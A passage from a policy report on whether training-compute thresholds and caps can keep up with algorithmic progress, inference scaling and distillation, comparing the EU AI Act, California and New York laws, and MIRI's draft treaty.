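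Some of that saving may come from teacher models whose compute the table doesn't include. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Interconnects doesn't think distillation is the main reason for GLM-5.3's progress. Its developer, Z.ai, credits more varied training tasks and more compute spent on them. A developer can't copy those tasks, or the systems for training on them, from another model's answers.

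Open models are already good enough for the gap to matter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for Firefox that hadn't yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The Decoder reports that AISI warns of a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models. The risk is irreversible because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

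### How forecasters have dated their estimates

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, then assumed that this requirement would fall in later years. Its median forecast for transformative AI was around 2050. According to Epoch AI, the writer Scott Alexander later pointed out that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated software progress. An error in the assumed rate of decline can make a forecast wrong even if the original compute estimate was right.

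Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff also used effective compute, and it let developers make up for less training compute with more runtime compute. The training threshold for an ability in such a model depends on the runtime budget. Epoch AI makes a similar adjustment to forecast dates in its Direct Approach. It estimates the physical FLOP available each year, then corrects for algorithmic progress.

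Such a correction becomes less certain the further ahead it is projected. Epoch AI's 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold a year is 0.3 to 1.7 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution on that scale, its standard deviation is about 0.55 orders of magnitude for one year, 1.1 for two and 2.7 for five. After 22 months, uncertainty about the rate alone has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the total in the earlier example. A forecast of danger-onset compute five years ahead would cover so many orders of magnitude that it could hardly guide a cap, and testing new models every few months would help much more.

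### Whether compute is still a useful guide to risk

Critics of compute thresholds, such as Sara Hooker in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argue that training compute is no longer linked closely enough to risk. As quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Hooker calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A later model supports this argument. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers GPT-4, whose 2023 versions score 122 and 126 on Epoch AI's index, but misses the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which scores 142 and was trained with a fifth as much compute.

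Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, adds that extra inference could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. Regulators can't simply add inference compute to the total, because the same weights could then be below the threshold on one person's computer and above it in a data center. Ord also sees a limit to the problem, since a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to make good use of most of it.

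In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend training compute as a first filter. Regulators need a cheap way to decide, before a model exists, whether it will need closer scrutiny. Training compute is easy to measure and correlates with capability, and later tests can correct misclassifications. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also calls thresholds simple and clean, but imprecise. Heim and Koessler expect regulators to update the threshold over time and combine it with other measures, of which they consider effective compute especially promising.

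Efficiency gains don't necessarily undermine this defense. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that when training becomes more efficient, more developers can reach a given level of capability, but those with the most compute can use the same methods to go further. New dangers should therefore usually appear first in the largest training runs, where a filter based on training compute will catch them, and society has some time to prepare before others can reproduce them.

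An estimate indexed to training FLOP may not stay stable for long. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that progress in hardware and software will erode many compute controls by making a given capability cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The compute needed to train a model with a given ability also falls 10-fold a year, so the hardware cost of training it falls about 15-fold a year.

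*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Regulators with limited staff would want to raise a reporting threshold to keep the number of models it covers manageable. But the training compute at which a given danger begins falls over time, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Regulators can let the threshold rise with the frontier if they use it only to identify models that may pose the newest dangers, but they have to lower a cap meant to prevent a specific capability.

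Mistakes also do more harm with a cap than with a filter. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, a filter makes the developer run some extra tests, while a cap stops anyone from training the model. If a dangerous model stays below a cap, there may be no further test to catch it. The case for using compute as a filter is therefore stronger than the case for using it as a cap.

The remaining option is to keep the danger distribution but make it conditional. In place of F(c), an estimator gives

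F(c | t, m, b)

where t is the date, m the methods and b the inference budget. Conditioning removes some apparent contradictions. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 don't show that compute is irrelevant to capability, because they come from different dates and used different methods. It also gives a cap a calculable lifetime. If the cap is k orders of magnitude below the point where the risk becomes unacceptable, and that point falls by d orders of magnitude a year, the cap lasts k / d years. The last column of the table of rates is this lifetime for a margin of one order of magnitude.

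A number that is revised over time is better than a fixed number or none, but only if institutions can revise it quickly enough. A tenfold margin that lasts 37 months leaves time to negotiate a new cap, but 9 months is probably too short unless the treaty sets out in advance how the cap will fall. Even a perfect schedule would cover only models that have not yet been trained.

### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

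Past rates of efficiency gains could overstate how quickly a cap would go out of date, because they come from a period when training runs kept growing. Gundlach and colleagues tested common improvements one at a time on small models, and most saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold saving, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they didn't test, the total saving at about 10^15 FLOP was 76-fold over 11 years, or about 1.5-fold a year. The rate was 2.1-fold a year for frontier training runs, whose compute kept growing.

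They suggest that much of the apparent progress over time comes from models getting larger. An improvement such as the Transformer saves more compute in larger models, so its measured gain rises each year as models grow, even without new inventions. Under a cap, models would stop growing and that part of the progress would stop.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme version of this idea in a formula:

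capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose a cap holds T at 100, in arbitrary units. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If the world worked like this, a cap would eventually become stable by itself.

Gundlach and colleagues measured slow progress in models trained with less than 10^18 FLOP, but the caps under discussion, 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, are millions of times higher. Models under these caps might therefore still benefit from most of the known methods whose gains depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a method that yields a 2-fold gain at 10^15 FLOP and a 1,000-fold gain at 10^25. A test at a single scale would not show that the gain grows.

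Better data is another reason to doubt that an estimate indexed to training FLOP can stay stable. Epoch AI argues that much of the recent progress came from cleaner, more targeted and often synthetic training text, which may work well without larger training runs. Capabilities rose over the year before February 2026 with little growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that need scale.

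The open models from the earlier comparison allow a rough check. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 used 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute and scored 142.2. Six months later, DeepSeek-V3.2 used 4.2 × 10^24 and scored 146.5. Scores therefore rose by about 8 points a year at almost constant compute, compared with 14 points a year at the frontier. Each score is uncertain by several points, and some of the gain may come from stronger teacher models. But if the comparison is roughly right, holding training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close to MIRI's proposed strict threshold, would have slowed progress by less than half.

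Below some minimum scale, new methods may hardly help. Ho and colleagues calculated that methods improved by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, but they never observed a saving that large between two actual models. They found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let extremely small models match much larger ones. Similarly, Epoch AI says reasoning training would probably have been wasted on GPT-2 but became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

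Any given dangerous capability probably requires some minimum training compute, but that minimum may be too low to serve as a practical cap. Training GPT-2 took several thousand times less compute than training the open models in the comparison, and nobody has shown where between them the methods stop working.

### Whether a cap would slow the research

A cap might also slow the discovery of better methods, and Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Researchers often can't tell which ideas work at scale until they try them at scale. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. A method can also look useless in a small experiment but work in a large one, and it might never get the large test.

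If this is the main constraint, the historical rates are too pessimistic for a world with a cap. In the earlier invented example, halving the pretraining rate g from 0.5 to 0.25 extends the lifetime of a 10^25 FLOP cap from 15 months to 22. The lower rate makes no difference to models that already exist.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* objects that researchers may have found methods that favor large models because they were building ever larger models and looked for methods to suit them. Under a cap, the same researchers would look for ways to get more out of 10^24 FLOP, and might find many that went unexplored while developers raced to scale. According to Interconnects, Z.ai is probably far more compute-efficient than OpenAI or Anthropic, as one would expect if scarce compute pushes developers toward efficiency. But Z.ai could learn from other developers' frontier models,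 and under a worldwide cap nobody would be training larger models to learn from.

A cap that limits only single training runs would leave labs most of the compute they now use for experiments, and they could run more experiments below the limit. They would probably work on reinforcement learning tasks, data and scaffolds, since they can improve all three without a larger pretraining run. Such a cap could therefore slow the drift in new models while speeding it up in released ones.

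Automating AI research would make the rate even harder to predict. Epoch AI's Ho leans toward thinking that a shortage of training compute would hold back a runaway acceleration, but gives roughly a 15% chance to something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year once AI research is automated. At that rate, a tenfold margin under a cap would last about ten weeks.

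## How compute rules and treaty proposals count enhancements

Laws in the European Union, California and New York use training compute only to decide which developers must assess and report on risks. Caps on training compute exist only in draft treaties. In both cases, the definition of which computation counts toward the total largely determines which enhancements the rule can cover.

### The European Union

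The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply.

"Cumulative" covers much more than pretraining. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of any AI-written training text that isn't public. The guidelines are not binding, but they explain how the Commission applies the Act. A developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

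Developers may leave out:

- the generation of AI-written text that is publicly available, since it may be impossible to tell from other public text
- the training of a teacher model used in distillation
- the training of models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- experiments that only taught researchers better methods

The exemption for teacher models excludes a large amount of compute. At 2N FLOP per token, R1 used about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to write the 4.3 billion tokens of examples that DeepSeek used for distillation. Pretraining R1 took 10,000 times as much. A developer that privately generated the same examples with a copy of R1 would count the compute used to generate them, including any answers it discarded, but not the compute used to pretrain R1.

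The guidelines are also lenient toward outsiders who modify a model. An outsider takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3-Base into R1-Zero used 0.5% to 2% of the original training compute, so an outsider could repeat one of the largest known gains from post-training and stay far below the limit. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and expects the rule to matter more as modifications use more compute.

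The Act has two ways to deal with gains that the FLOP count misses. The developer of a model over the threshold must keep assessing it for as long as it is in use, and these assessments should include the effects of new scaffolds. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document put the criteria for designation among the Commission's lower priorities for 2026.

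### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers above the threshold must publish information about their models, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

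The first version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, went further. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. JD Supra explains that it also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. In March 2026 the state dropped the distillation rule and both cost tests and copied California's definition almost word for word, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

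Both laws therefore exclude a small model trained on a frontier model's answers unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. This does less harm in a reporting law than it would in a cap, because the frontier model's developer still has to report on that model. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then require further legislation.

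### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would:

- ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP
- ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP
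- require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP, which could use only methods on an approved list
- keep every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility

Post-training has a separate limit because of models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many are public. Scher and colleagues think it's infeasible to stop people from using these models but feasible to stop large modifications to them.

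However, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took only 2 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP, so the draft would allow another run like it on any existing model if inspectors approved. Distillation takes even less compute. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama on R1's examples took at most 6 × 10^20 FLOP. A run of that size needs no approval and would take 16 H100s about half a day. The limit also applies to each run separately, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model.

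The draft sets no limit on inference. Members could keep running existing models in monitored data centers, and the definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting and anything else that doesn't change the weights. Scher and colleagues argue that it's much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. They also judged in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgment is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Scher and colleagues say that once a model is dangerous to run, governments have to control inference as well as training.

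### Banning the research

To keep its limits from going out of date, the draft would restrict research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train models outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for them. First, if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Second, some advances arrive all at once. The Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, and a similar jump in how well models use fine-tuning or inference could come with little warning. Third, someone might find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far less compute.

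They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for inspectors to interview and track. Their argument is more plausible for pretraining methods, which take large experiments to test, than for scaffolds, which a few programmers can write on ordinary computers. It's also unclear whether the draft covers scaffolds, because the commentary includes inference algorithms in the restricted research but the article itself mentions only training methods.

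MIRI has not replaced the 2025 draft, which it was still presenting in its *Summary* (2026). In July, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published a version under the same title, warning that new development methods could make the agreement less effective. Among rival proposals, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also relies on a ban above a set amount of compute. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have an international agency oversee both the training and the running of AI, and would let the agency lower the compute limit to make up for better algorithms.

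The main technical criticism of any such cap comes from Ord's Forethought essay, discussed earlier, which argues that extra inference could derail regulation based on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla tested this argument against MIRI's thresholds and concluded that they remain useful because of the cost and limits of extra inference. Another of Ord's arguments was harder to dismiss. A developer could have a model think for a long time to produce excellent training data, train a better model of the same size on that data, and repeat. Ruiloba Portilla couldn't observe anyone doing this, but found that the price of running one set of tests was falling about 73-fold a year, which makes such data much cheaper to produce. The FLOP used to generate the data would count under the EU guidelines if the data stayed private, but not under MIRI's definition of a training run, which excludes data generation.

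Others object that 10^24 FLOP is far too strict, since developers have trained models with hundreds of times more without causing a catastrophe. MIRI agrees that today's frontier models aren't dangerous in the relevant sense. It wants a low limit because nobody knows how far these models are from being dangerous, and because it expects methods to improve during the year or two before a treaty could take effect. It still calls the limit a gamble, since 10^24 FLOP might be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty starts.

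### One model under each rule

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer later adds a good scaffold and runs the model with 100 times the usual inference compute.

| Rule | After pretraining | After reinforcement learning | After the scaffold and extra inference |
|---|---|---|---|
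| EU AI Act (10^25) | Below | 10% above | No change |
| California's SB 53 (10^26) | Below | Below, at 11% of the threshold | No change |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 (10^26) | Below | Below, at 11% of the threshold | No change |
| MIRI's draft (10^24, or 10^23 for post-training) | 8 times the limit | 30 times the post-training limit | No change |

The last column is the same for every rule, although this step may add the most capability. If the scaffold has a CEG of 3, the extra inference has a CEG of 10, and the two gains multiply, the model performs like one trained with 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is over three times the threshold in California and New York, but both states still count the model's training compute as 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

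The EU result is uncertain because the Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30%. A developer's honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be within the permitted error and below the threshold.

It also matters who does the reinforcement learning. If a second company used 3 × 10^24 FLOP for it, that would be 37.5% of the original training compute, which is above the one-third limit, and that company would become responsible for the modified model. If it used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would stay below the limit. Total training compute would then be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, yet neither company would meet the usual test for systemic-risk duties. The one-third rule is only an indication, though, and the Commission could decide otherwise.

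Under MIRI's draft, the date of pretraining matters most. If the developer pretrained the model before the treaty took effect, it could keep using the model with any scaffold and still do one-thirtieth of the planned reinforcement learning in a single run.

If the model had also learned from a frontier model's answers, New York's original law would probably have covered it. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so this model would cost about $11 million, more than twice the old limit for distilled models. Today none of the four rules counts a teacher model's training compute, or the compute used in the experiments that produced the training methods, toward a student model's total.

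### How Anthropic has allowed for later gains

Company policies can account for gains that FLOP counts don't measure. The six-month trigger in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, described earlier, could cover a better scaffold even if the developer did no further training.

It is roughly consistent with the policy's other trigger, a fourfold increase in effective compute. If methods improve tenfold a year, effective compute rises fourfold in about seven months without more actual compute. But hacking ability can change faster, since GLM-5.3 made its large gains over GLM-5.2 in about two months.

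Version 3.4, from 2026, keeps the idea of effective compute. A regulator could use it too, but would need access to the developer's test results, because nobody can calculate effective compute from a count of chips. A new assessment also doesn't help much with a model whose weights are already public.

### What each remedy would fix, and its price

A safety margin is the simplest remedy and the only one that works against enhancements nobody has thought of. Suppose tests suggest that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, and a treaty sets the cap at 10^24. If scaffolds and extra inference use up a factor of 10, the remaining factor of 10 lasts between nine months and about three years at the rates in the previous section. A successful research ban would make it last longer. But the lower cap also forbids many harmless and useful models. MIRI's limit is already lower than the compute used to train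 DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

A larger margin is also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, they would reach 10^23 in 73 days. Lowering the cap to 10^23 would therefore make illegal training practical on unmonitored clusters, unless the limit on cluster size was lowered too. The draft's post-training limit is already 10^23, so it has the same problem, although reaching it would probably take at least six months because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently.

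Scheduled reductions in the cap can deal with steady progress. To keep pace with a tenfold annual fall in danger-onset compute, the cap would have to drop by 44% every quarter. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, it would reach 10^22 in two years, and 16 H100s can do that much training in about a week. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, so the cap would soon be too low for inspectors to enforce. With a threefold annual fall, the cap would take just over four years to reach 10^22. If danger-onset compute fell more slowly than the cap, the treaty would ban safe models for no benefit.

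Counting all training compute takes little effort and keeps developers from avoiding the rule by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. In the EU, it brings the hypothetical model under the rule. But it barely accounts for enhancements that use little compute. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the total and has a CEG of 10, counting it hardly changes the total. A rule that also counted the teacher model's compute would cover more distillation, but developers would have trouble applying it to web text written by unknown models.

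Limits on inference would close the largest gap in the table, but only for attacks that need a lot of compute. In the earlier example, a smaller model needed 3 × 10^20 FLOP for one dangerous task, which 16 H100s could do in about five hours, so preventing it would require monitoring very small users. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run may have used 10^25 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about 20 years. A treaty that monitors all clusters larger than 16 H100s could at least detect work on that scale. However, inspectors would need some information about what the models were doing, which governments and companies would be reluctant to share.

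Triggers based on tested capability count any enhancement that the testers use. *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly but rejects this as the main rule because the tests come only after training. Tests can also underestimate a model if the testers fail to draw out its full capability, a problem known as under-elicitation.

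Tests work better for adjusting a compute cap than for replacing it. Under the draft treaty, a technical body could test models trained within the limits, and reviews would track new prompting methods that make old models more capable. If a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP came close to a dangerous capability, the body would have a reason to lower the cap before anyone trained a stronger one. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), the 166 experts surveyed generally agreed that regulators need several types of threshold, each with its own purpose.

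### Whether a treaty can keep changing its limit

A cap that needs revising every few months may be unworkable, because companies couldn't plan and governments would have to reopen a difficult negotiation each time. The EU's experience supports this. The Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold without new legislation. France and Germany had been pressing it to raise the number, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The threshold dated from 2023, but by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Lowering a cap would probably be harder than raising a reporting threshold, because it would take something away from companies instead of pleasing them.

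Lasting limits were easier to set in older arms treaties. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful now as it was then, but training with 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model every year.

To address this, the draft would allow the limits to be changed without amending the treaty. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Review conferences would take place only every three years. If the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous fell tenfold each year, it would fall by a factor of 1,000 between conferences. Most adjustments would therefore depend on the emergency power, and either country could make a reduction lapse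 by not approving it.

Negotiators could reverse that default by writing a schedule of reductions into the treaty from the start, so that the cap would fall automatically unless both countries agreed to stop it. Companies would know the limits years ahead. This would also remove most of the objection to frequent revision, because the countries wouldn't have to negotiate each reduction. But they would have to accept the whole schedule when they signed, while its costs were still uncertain.

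A better procedure for revising the cap won't help once the cap has fallen to the amount of compute a small, hidden cluster can supply, because the difficulty then is enforcing a cap that low.
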